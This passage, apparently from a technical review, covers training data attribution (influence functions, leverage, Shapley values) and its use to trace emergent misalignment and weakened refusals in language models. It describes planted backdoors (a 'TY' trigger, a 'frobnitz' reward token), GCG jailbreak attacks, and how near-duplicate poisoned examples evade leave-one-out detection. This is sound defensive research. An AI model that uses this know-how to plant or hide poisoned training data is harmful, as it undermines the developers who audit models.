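MAGIC computes the derivative exactly, including the effects of more elaborate optimisers. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the random seed, removed random 1% subsets of the training data, and compared the predicted losses with the actual losses after retraining. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier, against 0.25 for the best existing method. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model, further trained on instructions, where existing methods did no better than chance.

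The calculation runs backwards from the query, so a single pass gives a score for every training example. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that this pass also predicts the effect of removing any subset, but that each new query needs its own pass. The pass has to retrace all of training, so it takes at least as much computation as the original run. That much computation might be acceptable for the career advice model, because the query combines all 440 replies into one number and a single pass could replace 5,900 retrainings.

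The estimates can match retraining poorly when training runs are long. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small language models from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. For a model with 86 million parameters, the quantity that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, that compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Capping the growth gave finite scores, but they barely predicted the results of retraining, with datamodeling scores of 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs.

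The estimates matched retraining much better over short stretches of training. Starting from saved checkpoints of a 152-million-parameter model, Lee and colleagues attributed only the next 100 steps and obtained scores between 0.86 and 0.99. Dot products of gradients at a single checkpoint scored close to zero on the same retraining runs. With the smaller model, a 400-step stretch scored −0.08, but the batch size changed along with the number of steps, so either change could explain the low score.

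One pass over 5,900 examples in batches of 32 takes 185 steps, which is between the training lengths that worked and the one that failed. Together with the result for Gemma-2B, this suggests that MAGIC could work for fine-tuning on bad advice. Anyone using it would first have to check the scores against at least a few retrained models.

### Different seeds, different rankings

MAGIC's correlation of 0.97 is for leave-one-out effects within a single training run, while LoRIF's 0.40 is for effects averaged over 50 seeds. Which effect is measured would matter little if the same examples ranked highest in every run.

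Influence estimates generally do not agree from one training run to another. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, and the rank correlations between runs were between −0.01 and 0.09. Older methods have a similar problem. *f-INE* (2025) shows that scores from influence functions, TRAK and TracIn vary with the order of the data. In one small example, a training point had high influence when it came early in training and much less when it came late.

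Averaging over runs recovers the part that the runs share, but it can take many of them. Think of an example's effect in one run as its average effect plus a deviation peculiar to that run. If the effects in two runs have correlation $r$, the averages over two separate groups of $m$ runs have correlation

$$\frac{m\,r}{1+(m-1)\,r}.$$

With $r=0.09$, the highest value Lee and colleagues found, 50 runs give 0.83. With $r=0.004$, which Karthikeyan and Søgaard measured on one set of handwritten characters, 50 runs give only 0.17, and reaching 0.9 would take about 2,200 runs. (The formula is exact for ordinary correlations and approximate for ranks.) Noise that remains in the measured effects after 50 seeds may therefore account for part of the gap between LoRIF's 0.40 and a perfect score.

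Someone cleaning a dataset before training a new model needs to know the average effect across training runs, so a ranking from one run could be nearly useless to them even if it was almost perfect for that run. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging their scores over several seeds would give the average effect, but would require one backward pass per seed.

Patterns across whole categories of data were more stable than the ranks of single blocks. Lee and colleagues used four kinds of arithmetic text. In every configuration, two of them, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts, appeared among the most helpful 5% of blocks at 2.1 to 2.6 times their normal rate, and at about the same rate among the most harmful 5%. No single worked example, however, was reliably important from one run to the next. When the researchers removed all the worked examples during a later stretch of training,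 the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. When they removed the arithmetic facts, it solved 126. The worked examples had the same format as the test, which partly explains their importance.

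## When many examples teach the same thing

Noise between runs is one reason the worked examples in Lee and colleagues' arithmetic data mattered as a group but not individually. Redundancy can produce the same result without any noise. When several examples teach the same thing, the true leave-one-out effect of each can be close to zero, even though together they cause the behaviour.

### Copies divide their leverage

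Suppose that $m$ examples in a linear regression have identical inputs. Their rows in the design matrix are equal, so the hat-matrix entry $h_{ij}$ for any two of them equals their common leverage $h_i$. The squared entries of a row add up to its diagonal entry, and $m$ of those squares are now $h_i^2$:

$$h_i = \sum_j h_{ij}^2 \;\ge\; m\,h_i^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h_i \le \frac1m .$$

The bound still holds with a ridge penalty, because the squares then add up to less than $h_i$. It also holds for gradient features if the copies have the same output gradient.

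The five-point example shows what copying does to the effects. Enter the last point, at position 10 with target 15, more than once, and let the query be the prediction at 10:

| Copies | Leverage of each | Deleting one | Sum of the single effects | Deleting all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.920 | −4.60 | −4.60 | −4.60 |
| 2 | 0.479 | −0.19 | −0.38 | −4.79 |
| 3 | 0.324 | −0.07 | −0.20 | −4.86 |
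| 10 | 0.099 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −4.96 |

These effects are exact because they come from refitting. With two copies, deleting both has 12.5 times the effect you would get by adding up the effects of deleting each one alone. With ten copies, the factor is more than 100. Adding a second copy barely changes the fitted line, but it reduces the effect of deleting one copy from 4.60 to 0.19.

With two copies, neither copy's leverage exceeds twice the average, the threshold that flagged the original point. With three copies, the point at 1 has the highest leverage, and deleting it or the point at 4 changes the prediction more than deleting a copy does. The sign of the change still helps identify the copies, because only deleting a copy lowers the prediction. In a large dataset, though, an effect this small would be hard to tell from noise.

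The leverage of near-duplicates is less predictable because it depends on the damping, and it can reach its maximum even when deleting one of them has almost no effect. Suppose two gradients of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.99. With damping of 0.1, each has a leverage of 0.52, close to that of an exact copy. Without damping, each has a leverage of 1, because the model can use the small difference between them to fit each one separately. Deleting one has little effect in either case. If training has to raise the output on both examples by 1, the undamped model trained without one of them still raises the output on that example by 0.99. The increase falls to zero only if both are deleted.

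### The exact formula for a set

The argument that gave the leave-one-out identity also works for a set $T$ of $k$ examples. Let $r_T$ be the column of their left-out residuals, which are their targets minus the predictions of a model fitted without any of them. If we replace their targets with those predictions, the best fit to the altered data is the model fitted without $T$. The targets have moved by $-r_T$, so the fitted values in $T$ have moved by $-H_{TT}\,r_T$, where $H_{TT}$ is the block of the hat matrix with rows and columns in $T$. The left-out residuals are therefore the ordinary residuals plus this movement:

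$$r_T = e_T + H_{TT}\,r_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_T = (I-H_{TT})^{-1}e_T .$$

The effect on a prediction at $x_*$ is

$$\Delta_T = -x_*^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}X_T^\top\,(I-H_{TT})^{-1}e_T ,$$

where the rows of $X_T$ are the inputs of the deleted examples. Hu and colleagues use this formula to show what each shortcut leaves out. Adding up influence functions replaces $(I-H_{TT})^{-1}$ with the identity matrix. Adding up exact single deletions keeps the diagonal of $H_{TT}$ and sets every other entry to zero, and the entries it drops are the ones that record overlap between examples.

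For two copies of the last point, all four entries of $H_{TT}$ are 0.479. Multiplying each residual of 0.21 by $1/(1-2\times0.479)=24$ gives the correct left-out residual of 5. One compromise is to expand the inverse as the series $I+H_{TT}+H_{TT}^2+\cdots$ and stop after the second term. Here that gives −0.39 instead of −4.79, because the series converges very slowly when the deleted examples supply nearly all the curvature in some direction.

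Overlapping examples can also cancel each other's effects. Hu and colleagues give cases in which deleting either of two examples alone raises a prediction, but deleting both raises it less than deleting just one. A list of the examples with the largest individual effects can therefore include some that weaken the combined effect of deleting the set.

Another correction deals with a different source of interaction. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, keep the summed estimate $\delta$ of the parameter change but include the curvature of the query:

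$$\Delta_T \approx \nabla\phi^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top\nabla^2\phi\,\delta .$$

The second term is a sum over pairs of deleted examples. In logistic regression, each pair contributes the product of its two residuals times a measure of how similar the inputs are, so similar examples with the same label add to the term and similar examples with different labels subtract from it. The estimates tracked retraining substantially better than plain sums did in all six combinations of dataset and model tested, with models ranging from logistic regression to a small convolutional network.

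It would not help with the copied point. A linear model's prediction is linear in its parameters, so the extra term is zero. If the query is instead half the squared distance between the prediction at 10 and the value 10, deleting both copies changes it by −11.5. The summed influence functions give −0.96, and the extra term changes that to −0.94, which is slightly further from the true change. The main error is in $\delta$, which the method does not correct.

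### Clusters that hide each other

Statisticians call this masking, because one outlier hides the effect of another. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, show that masking can occur without exact copies. They generated 1,000 points around a line with slope −1 and added a cluster of ten points far to the right. The fitted slope was 0.52 with the cluster and −0.99 without it. They then looked for the ten points whose removal would do most to reverse the sign. Ranking points by the exact effect of deleting each one alone selected a mixture of cluster points and ordinary ones, and removing those ten left the slope positive.

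They also prove a limiting case for a line through the origin. As two neighbouring points move further out together, the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone tends to zero, while the effect of deleting both tends to a fixed, generally nonzero amount.

A greedy search did find the ten points. It deletes the most influential example, refits, recalculates all the effects and repeats. In the five-point example with three copies, a search for deletions that lower the prediction would reduce it by 0.07, then 0.19, then 4.60. Someone who stopped after two steps would conclude that these points hardly matter. Hu and colleagues found that this kind of search also beat a single ranking for a small neural network on handwritten digits. But they prove that it can fail with copies, because it starts with the example that has the largest single effect, and that example may lie outside the most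 influential group.

The earlier study *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) found that summed influence functions ranked groups of training examples well in logistic regression, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. It also raised the possibility that summing could fail for a cluster in which deleting one point changes little but deleting all of them changes a lot. To look for such failures, the researchers built 1,700 groups per dataset, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, and chose many of them for similar features, similar gradients or large influence.

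The same study explains when this should stop working. For $m$ copies of one example with generalised leverage $h$, the Newton step equals the summed influence estimate divided by $1-mh$. The divisor is near zero only when few other examples point in the same direction. The team used this to build artificial datasets where influence functions ranked groups of copies poorly. In ordinary datasets, the remaining examples usually resemble the ones removed, which may be why the rankings held up. Data planted to teach a model something found nowhere else in the dataset would be much closer to the artificial case.

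### How errors grow with the number of deletions

Rescaled influence functions, which add up Newton steps for single deletions, come with a guarantee that assumes little overlap. In least squares, the overlap between two examples is the size of their hat-matrix entry $h_{ij}$. If no entry exceeds $\delta$ and no leverage exceeds $h_{\max}$, the theorem of Rubinstein and Hopkins covers sets of at most

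$$k \le \frac{1-h_{\max}}{2\delta}$$

examples. For exact copies, $\delta$ is at least their leverage. With two copies of the point at 10, the limit is 0.54, so the theorem does not cover even one deletion. Copies that share their direction with plenty of other data have low leverage, and the theorem may then cover deleting all of them.

In their later analysis of logistic regression, Rubinstein and Hopkins work out how the errors grow when someone deletes $k$ of $n$ examples from a model with $d$ normally distributed features. Both $k$ and $d$ must be much smaller than $\sqrt n$. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the errors in the parameters are:

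| Deleted set | Newton step for the whole set: distance from retraining | Influence function: distance from that Newton step |
|---|---|---|
| Random | $kd/n^2$ | $(k^{3/2}d^{1/2}+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ |
| Worst choice | $(kd+k^2)/n^2$ | $(k^2+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ |

When $k$ is much smaller than $d$, the Newton step is more accurate by a factor of about $\sqrt{d/k}$, so its advantage shrinks as the set grows. Relative errors are easier to interpret. Deleting a random set changes the parameters by about $\sqrt{kd}/n$, so the influence function's relative error is about

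$$\frac{k+d}{n},$$

the fraction of the data deleted plus the average leverage. Dividing each example's estimate by $1-h_i$ corrects for leverage but not for the fraction deleted. Removing a random tenth of the data also removes about a tenth of the curvature in every direction, so the remaining model moves further than the sum of single deletions predicts.

Rubinstein and Hopkins therefore add a second correction. Their doubly rescaled influence function multiplies the sum of single Newton steps by

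$$\frac{n}{n-k}.$$

For random sets, this brings the estimate about as close to retraining as the full Newton step. The estimate was substantially more accurate than the singly rescaled version, especially for large removals, both in a simulation with 65,536 examples and 512 features and on film reviews. The factor is the same for every set of a given size, so it cannot change a linear datamodeling score, which compares only the ranks of equally large subsets.

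The second correction helps little with copies. With two copies among six points, it multiplies the sum of −0.38 by 1.5, giving −0.57 instead of the correct −4.79. Deleting the copies removes almost all the curvature in one direction and little in others, which a single factor cannot represent. The results for the worst choice of set do not cover this case either. They let an adversary choose which examples to delete, but they assume the examples come from a normal distribution, which almost never produces near-duplicates in high dimensions, whereas someone who plants data can add them deliberately.

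### Near-duplicates in a language model

In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of near-duplicates by training GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, 1,000 times. Their data contained 1,000 unique question-and-answer records and 100 groups of five near-duplicates. Each group had a real answer and four versions of it, each with one random token replaced. Each training run included each record with probability one half. For every pair of records, they compared the average loss on one record between models trained with and without the other.

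Leaving out a unique record raised the loss on that record by 1.41 on average, compared with 0.50 for a record with near-duplicates. Yet when given the question, the models reproduced the near-duplicated answers much more closely. The overlap between the models' output and the true answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.36 for these records and 0.07 for unique ones. A ranking by self-influence would therefore have placed the better-memorised records lower.

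These experiments concern memorised answers, and planted harmful examples may behave differently. But the mechanism does not depend on the content of the examples. If someone adds the same harmful instruction in several slightly different wordings, each version can have a small leave-one-out effect even when removing all of them together has a large effect.

The 5,900 exchanges containing bad career advice repeat each other more loosely. Their wording differs, but they may all push the model in a common direction, roughly towards giving harmful answers. If only that direction mattered, the examples would share a total leverage of at most 1, or an average of at most 0.00017 each. But each example's topic, phrasing or format also gives it a distinct gradient component, which could raise its leverage to nearly 1 if damping is weak. Leverage would then mostly measure how an example differs from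 the rest, even though the behaviour comes from what the examples have in common.

### What "responsible" should mean

Suppose a harmful behaviour appears if and only if the training data contain at least one of $m$ copies of an example. Since any copy is enough, no single copy is necessary when $m$ is 2 or more, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero.

Averaging over random subsets gives a different answer. *Datamodels* and the experiments of Meeus and colleagues both use such subsets. If each example is included with probability one half, a copy makes a difference only when the other $m-1$ copies are all absent, which happens with probability $1/2^{m-1}$.

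The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. Here it works by adding the training examples one at a time in random order and crediting each with the change it causes on arrival, averaged over all orders. Only the first copy to arrive causes a change, so each gets $1/m$:

| Copies | Leave-one-out effect (size) | Average over random halves | Shapley value |
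|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

Using random halves of the data therefore helps when there are a few copies but not when there are many. The result also depends on how many copies it takes to produce the behaviour. If it takes at least 50 out of 100, each copy makes a difference in about 8% of random halves. If one is enough, that share is practically zero. The Shapley value is 0.01 in both cases, because it effectively averages over every possible fraction of the data. For language models, this average includes models trained on almost no data, which may not be informative about the model being investigated.

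No score in the table ranks a copy from a large group highly. The copies' Shapley values do add up to the group's total effect, whereas their leave-one-out effects would add up to zero. An investigator who already knew which examples belonged together could therefore use Shapley values to see that the group was responsible.

The linear datamodeling score is also poor at detecting this failure. If each of its random subsets contains half the data, all ten copies are missing from only about one subset in 1,024, so a test with 50 subsets would probably never leave out the whole group. Hu and colleagues raise the broader concern that a method may score well because it shares the score's assumption that effects add up.

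More training runs do not solve the problem either. Mlodozeniec and colleagues averaged over a very large number of runs and could then measure leave-one-out effects in a small network that predicts concrete strength, but averaging cannot make a redundant example's effect large.

The right measure depends on the decision. A leave-one-out effect is right for deciding whether to delete one document, and a Shapley value is a reasonable way to divide credit or blame among the people who supplied the data. To explain or remove a harmful behaviour, an investigator needs a set of examples whose joint deletion makes the behaviour disappear. There may be several such sets, and checking every possible set is infeasible, so the practical approach is to group similar examples and delete whole groups.

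Influence scores can help form the groups. For each record, Meeus and colleagues divided the largest influence on it by the second largest. The ratio averaged 9.1 for unique records and 1.3 for those with near-duplicates. In a set of 20,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, they used low ratios to find near-duplicates that nobody had planted.

Deleting groups also makes the effects easier to measure. Suppose the rate of harmful replies varied by one percentage point between fine-tuning runs. After 1,000 runs on random halves of the career advice data, the standard error for each example's effect would be about 0.06 points, nine times the average effect of 0.007 points per example. If the investigator instead divided the data into ten groups and included each at random, the standard error would be about 0.5 points after 16 runs, compared with an average effect of 4 points per group. However, if the groups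 all teach the same thing, deleting any one may change very little, and the investigator would have to delete several together.

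## Harmful behaviour in language models: what attribution has found

Most researchers who trace harmful behaviour also work with groups of training examples. They score every example against the behaviour, remove those at one end of the ranking, retrain the model and measure the behaviour again.

### Filtering the bad career advice

Paulo and colleagues ranked the 5,900 career advice examples by their estimated influence on the log-probability query, using EK-FAC to approximate the curvature. They computed gradients at the end of fine-tuning and only for the adapter's parameters. To test the ranking, they removed a fifth of the data (1,180 examples) and trained 12 new models. Their baseline was WildGuard, a classifier for harmful requests and replies. WildGuard labels all the bad advice as unsafe, so they sorted the examples by its log-probabilities instead.

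| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned replies after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Highest EK-FAC scores | about 40% |
| Lowest EK-FAC scores | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no clear change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The results hardly changed when the team repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant, so shorter training does not explain these differences. Ranking examples by reply length or training loss gave little or no separation. Training loss roughly measures the size of an example's residuals, so in this dataset large residuals alone do not identify the examples that matter.

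The examples overlap heavily in their effect. Deleting a random fifth of them barely changed the misalignment rate, and deleting the highest-scoring fifth lowered it by only 5 points. If each example contributed an equal, additive share of the 40-point rise, deleting any fifth would have lowered the rate by 8 points. Training on a random 5% of the data (295 examples, or about 18 training steps) produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it.

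The lowest-scoring examples are probably milder versions of the rest. A model trained only on the lowest-scoring fifth still becomes misaligned, but deleting the lowest-scoring examples from the full dataset makes the model more misaligned, probably because they dilute the effect of stronger examples. The sign of an example's leave-one-out effect therefore depends on what else is in the dataset. Training on the lowest fifth alone also reduced bad career advice, from about 95% of replies to slightly below 80%, so part of the difference in misalignment comes from how well the model learned the narrow task.

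One of the ten examples with the highest influence scores tells a customer service worker to explain a career break by claiming to have been undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the ten lowest recommends a free beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience who asked for advanced courses in a project management method. To test whether more outrageous advice scores higher, Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, overconfidence, potential for harm and other properties. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with the influence scores, but selecting data by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting by influence. The researchers have no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential.

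The ranking is informative in the middle as well as at the ends. When the team divided the data into ten equal parts by score and trained on each separately, the highest-scoring tenth gave a misalignment rate about 20 points above that of a random tenth, and the lowest-scoring tenth about 20 points below. The rate mostly fell as the scores fell.

The scores do not seem to be fitted to the test, even though the same 44 questions supply the query and measure misalignment. A query built from only half of the questions gave very similar results on the full set. More convincingly, queries built from one category of question, such as everyday interpersonal advice, also predicted misalignment in the other categories, though a query from the matching category did slightly better.

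### Recognising bad advice and finding its effects

In another experiment, Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Filtering by EK-FAC removed fewer bad examples than filtering by WildGuard, but the retrained models were still slightly less misaligned.

Labels record whether advice is bad, but not how much a particular piece of bad advice changes the model. This matters for filtering because a filter that can remove only a fixed number of examples does better by removing the most influential ones first. A high AUC against labels is therefore weak evidence that a method estimates influence well, and a method with a mediocre AUC may still do so.

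### How much of the formula the ranking needs

The team also tried a simpler score, the cosine similarity between the query gradient and each example's loss gradient. It uses no curvature and divides out the length of the loss gradient, which contains most of the effect of leverage and residual size. In a model with one output, the only part of the residual left would be its sign. A language model has a residual for every possible token at every position, so their relative sizes still affect the gradient's direction.

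Cosine similarity worked nearly as well as EK-FAC on career advice and on two similar datasets of bad advice about cars and education. This is surprising because leaving out the curvature greatly lowered the datamodeling scores of TRAK on cats and dogs and of gradient dot products on GPT-2. However, the task here is easier, because a method only has to tell strongly influential fifths of the data from weakly influential ones, while the datamodeling score compares random subsets that differ much less. Dividing by gradient length also stops a few long gradients from dominating, which is part of what the inverse matrix does. Paulo and colleagues did not report results for raw dot products, so their experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

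For the leverage heuristic, this means a ranking can predict the effect of removing a fifth of the data without using gradient length. Leverage may still matter for the exact size of the effect of deleting a single example, which these experiments did not measure.

### Scores from another model

Paulo and colleagues repeated the filtering on ten more models from the Qwen and Llama families, with one to fourteen billion parameters. In every model, removing the highest-scoring fifth of examples left less misalignment than removing the lowest-scoring fifth. But the ranking of examples differed between models. For car advice, the rank correlation between different models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and for career and education advice it was sometimes negative. Scores from two training runs of the same model with different seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85.

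That agreement between seeds is far higher than the correlations of at most 0.09 that Lee and colleagues found between pretraining runs. Short fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained model probably diverge less. However, agreement shows only that the estimates are stable, and they could all share the same error.

Filtering OLMo's training data with scores from other models still helped, but less than using OLMo's own scores. Scores from a model in the same family were not consistently better than scores from other families, and the best substitute for a Qwen or Llama model sometimes came from a different family. An example that matters a lot in one model may therefore matter much less in another trained on the same data.

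### Insecure code

The insecure code that first produced emergent misalignment has nothing obvious in common with the harmful replies. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for a connection in the gradients of 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. They scored each program by the average similarity between its gradient and those of a misaligned model's harmful replies. To save computation, they used only the last four blocks of the network, compressed the gradients as *LoRIF* does, and left out *LoRIF*'s curvature correction.

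The table gives the probability that a random insecure program scores higher than a random secure one:

| Model that computes the gradients | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, with the other model's harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |

After fine-tuning on insecure code, the connection between that code and harmful replies is strong for Mistral but weak for Qwen. For Qwen, it reverses when the harmful replies come from Mistral. The secure programs then score higher than the insecure ones about three quarters of the time, so an investigator relying on the scores would have blamed the harmless data.

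Another weakness of these figures as evidence of attribution is that the misaligned models had trained on the insecure programs but not the secure ones. A gradient step on a secure program would partly undo what the model had just learned, so some of the separation may reflect which programs the model had already seen. Reddy and colleagues did not delete any programs and retrain. Their result shows that the gradients of insecure code and of harmful replies can be related, but it does not identify which insecure programs caused the harmful behaviour.

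### Filtering a million ordinary examples

Reddy and colleagues did retrain in a second experiment, on Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples with little openly harmful content. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and the team wanted to find the examples responsible. They scored every example by its gradient similarity to 43,469 unsafe replies from a separate safety dataset. The highest-scoring 20% were removed to make a filtered dataset, SafeTulu. They then trained three small models on it, three times each, and attacked them with GCG, a method that searches for a string of characters which makes the model comply with a harmful request. The attack succeeded at these rates:

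| Model | All data | Filtered by a language model judge | Filtered by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 22%" is a relative reduction, equivalent to the fall of 10.7 percentage points for Qwen. Scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and medicine stayed close to those of models trained on the full dataset. The filtered models also resisted a multi-turn attack better than the alternatives.

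For Llama, the success rate fell from 38.0% to 35.0% when the team removed 5% of the data, to 33.7% at 10% and to 30.3% at 20%. When the team removed 40%, the rate rose to 39.0%, presumably because the filter had begun to remove examples that help the model refuse.

Even when it removed only 20% of the data overall, the filter removed about 40% of the examples in two safety-related subsets of Tulu 3. One of the examples it removed was a plain refusal of an illegal request. An example's similarity to unsafe replies probably reflects shared topic as well as harmfulness. An earlier method contrasts unsafe and safe replies to the same prompts, which should cancel the effect of topic, but it did worse in the team's comparison.

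Reddy and colleagues also found patterns in the data that look harmless. In one mathematics subset, the filter removed examples containing failed Python runs at 1.71 times the subset's average rate. Arithmetic told as a story and simple requests for a function were over-represented in other subsets. The team describes these patterns as suggestive. They propose testing one by removing only the failed Python runs and retraining, but they did not do so.

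All the scores came from Qwen 3 0.6B, which had not been fine-tuned on Tulu 3 and was smaller than any of the models the scores were used to protect. These scores transferred much better than those for insecure code. Reddy and colleagues suggest that a general weakening of safety leaves a simpler signal than emergent misalignment does.

### Tracing a concept instead of a reply

A query built from particular replies can pick up incidental details of those replies. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the replies with a direction in the model's internal activations that represents a trait, such as being evil. If $a_\ell(x;\theta)$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ for input $x$, and $v$ is the trait's direction, the query becomes

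$$\phi(\theta) = v^\top a_\ell(x;\theta).$$

The rest is an ordinary influence function, with EK-FAC for the curvature and the loss gradient of the training example. Kowal and colleagues first simplify it by replacing the curvature matrix with the identity and dropping the matrices that connect activations to parameters, which leaves $v$ times the derivative of the example's loss with respect to the activations. They then approximate this using the difference between the activations for the training reply and those for the model's own reply to the same prompt. This difference acts as a residual, because it compares the target with what the model already does. Their simplest score, the vector filter, leaves out the model's own reply and keeps only $v^\top a_\ell$ for the training example.

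One study fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four half-harmful, half-harmless datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. The study then removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the models, and used a judge model to rate how evil their replies were on a scale from 0 to 100.

Concept Influence generally filtered better than ordinary influence functions. Training on only the highest-scoring 10–20% of examples often gave a more evil model than training on everything. With insecure code, the model trained on the full dataset had an average evil score near 1, and the model trained on the selected subset scored about ten times as high. The simplified versions did well where the training data resembled the test, as with medical advice, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics problems.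 Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter and about 20 minutes with either influence method.

The methods ranked differently on real data. Fine-tuning on OpenAssistant, a set of volunteer-written conversations, raised a base model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. The vector filter, which needs the least compute, did best here, although it uses neither curvature nor residual and cannot estimate the effect of a deletion.

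Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of such directions in pretraining. They found that fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthens internal features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Amplifying single features in aligned models raised misalignment to as much as 62%, so the features can cause the behaviour. They then searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found stories about villains and domination. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, points out that this search shows only a correlation between the documents and the features. Showing that the stories had any causal effect would require pretraining a model without them.

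### Behaviour that nobody planted

Most of these studies begin with data that the researchers know to be bad, but Xiao and Aranguri (2026) started from a fault that OLMo 2 7B developed in ordinary training. The model complied with dangerous requests when they came with harmless formatting instructions. It began doing this during direct preference optimisation, in which each training example contains a preferred and a rejected reply to the same prompt. According to *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a page on the work by the interpretability company Goodfire, the model had previously refused some of these requests.

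Xiao and Aranguri ranked the examples with a probe, a direction in the model's activations. Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected replies in those examples instead reduced it by 78%. The larger effect of swapping is consistent with the regression formulas, in which deleting an example is equivalent to moving its target to the value the other data predict, while swapping the labels moves the target past that value. The probe outperformed gradient-based attribution and a language model judge, and cost less than a tenth as much.

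Other natural behaviours have been much harder to remove. In the forum post *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried language model judges, probes, activation-based scores and gradient methods including EK-FAC on behaviours that OLMo learns from supervised fine-tuning. On most of these behaviours, though not on refusals, no method beat removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model say "Your feelings are valid" any less often.

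The methods did work on a test dataset that mixed harmless examples with ones that cause emergent misalignment. A language model judge performed best, followed by a probe. This differs from the results of Paulo and colleagues, but the judge's task is easier when most of the data are harmless than when every example is bad advice.

Rosser and Lee also found that training on a narrow part of the data, such as coding problems alone, could reproduce most of the general assistant-like behaviours. If many kinds of example lead to the same behaviour, a model can still learn it from the others after the examples that state it openly are deleted. A commenter could not reproduce one of the post's initial figures and asked for the code, so the exact numbers need checking.

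### Finding planted examples

Some of the highest success rates come from tests in which researchers hide bad examples in a dataset and try to find them. Li and colleagues hid 250 harmful examples among 4,750 harmless ones and proposed a score that uses activations instead of parameter gradients. They take the activations at the last token of the prompt and append the derivative of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the reply. The score is the cosine similarity between the resulting vectors for a training example and a harmful reply. It includes some information about the residual but none about curvature.

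On the three models tested, the team's score had an area under the precision-recall curve between 0.997 and 1.000. LESS, the best gradient method, reached 0.59 to 0.73, and influence functions reached 0.09 to 0.22. The team also planted a backdoor by adding "TY" to the start of 250 prompts and an insult to each reply. Their score again found nearly all of these examples, while most gradient methods were close to chance.

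The planted examples are very easy to recognise, though. The hidden harmful examples and the test prompts come from the same collection, and the published ones begin with phrases like "Sure, here's". In the backdoor data, a text search for "TY" would have found every planted example. Li and colleagues didn't include such a search as a baseline or retrain the model without the examples they found. Because 250 examples taught the same behaviour, deleting any one might have had almost no effect.

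Nautiyal planted a behaviour in Qwen2.5 1.5B during reinforcement learning and first checked that the planted data caused it. The model learned to answer prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with the token "QZXBT". A few supervised examples introduced the association, and some replies containing the token earned a bonus reward during the first 200 of 1,000 training steps. In a closely matched earlier set-up, retraining without the rewarded replies lowered the share of test prompts that produced the token by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 in three runs, while removing the same number of other replies changed nothing.

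The training method, GRPO, has the model write several replies to each prompt. It weights each reply's gradient by how far its reward is above or below the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. If every reply in a group earns the same reward, the group contributes nothing. Nautiyal ranked the replies by several attribution scores and also by the length of the gradient alone, without any query. The table gives the fraction of top-ranked replies that had really received the bonus:

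| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity with the query | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TRAK-style score, with an inverse matrix | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| Gradient length, no query | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

Length alone did better than the other scores in two of the three runs. The bonus made rewards differ within groups, which produced non-zero gradients. All the methods were therefore largely finding the steps at which the model learned anything. Among those steps, every method was inevitably close to chance, because all the replies in a step shared one gradient in this part of the experiment.

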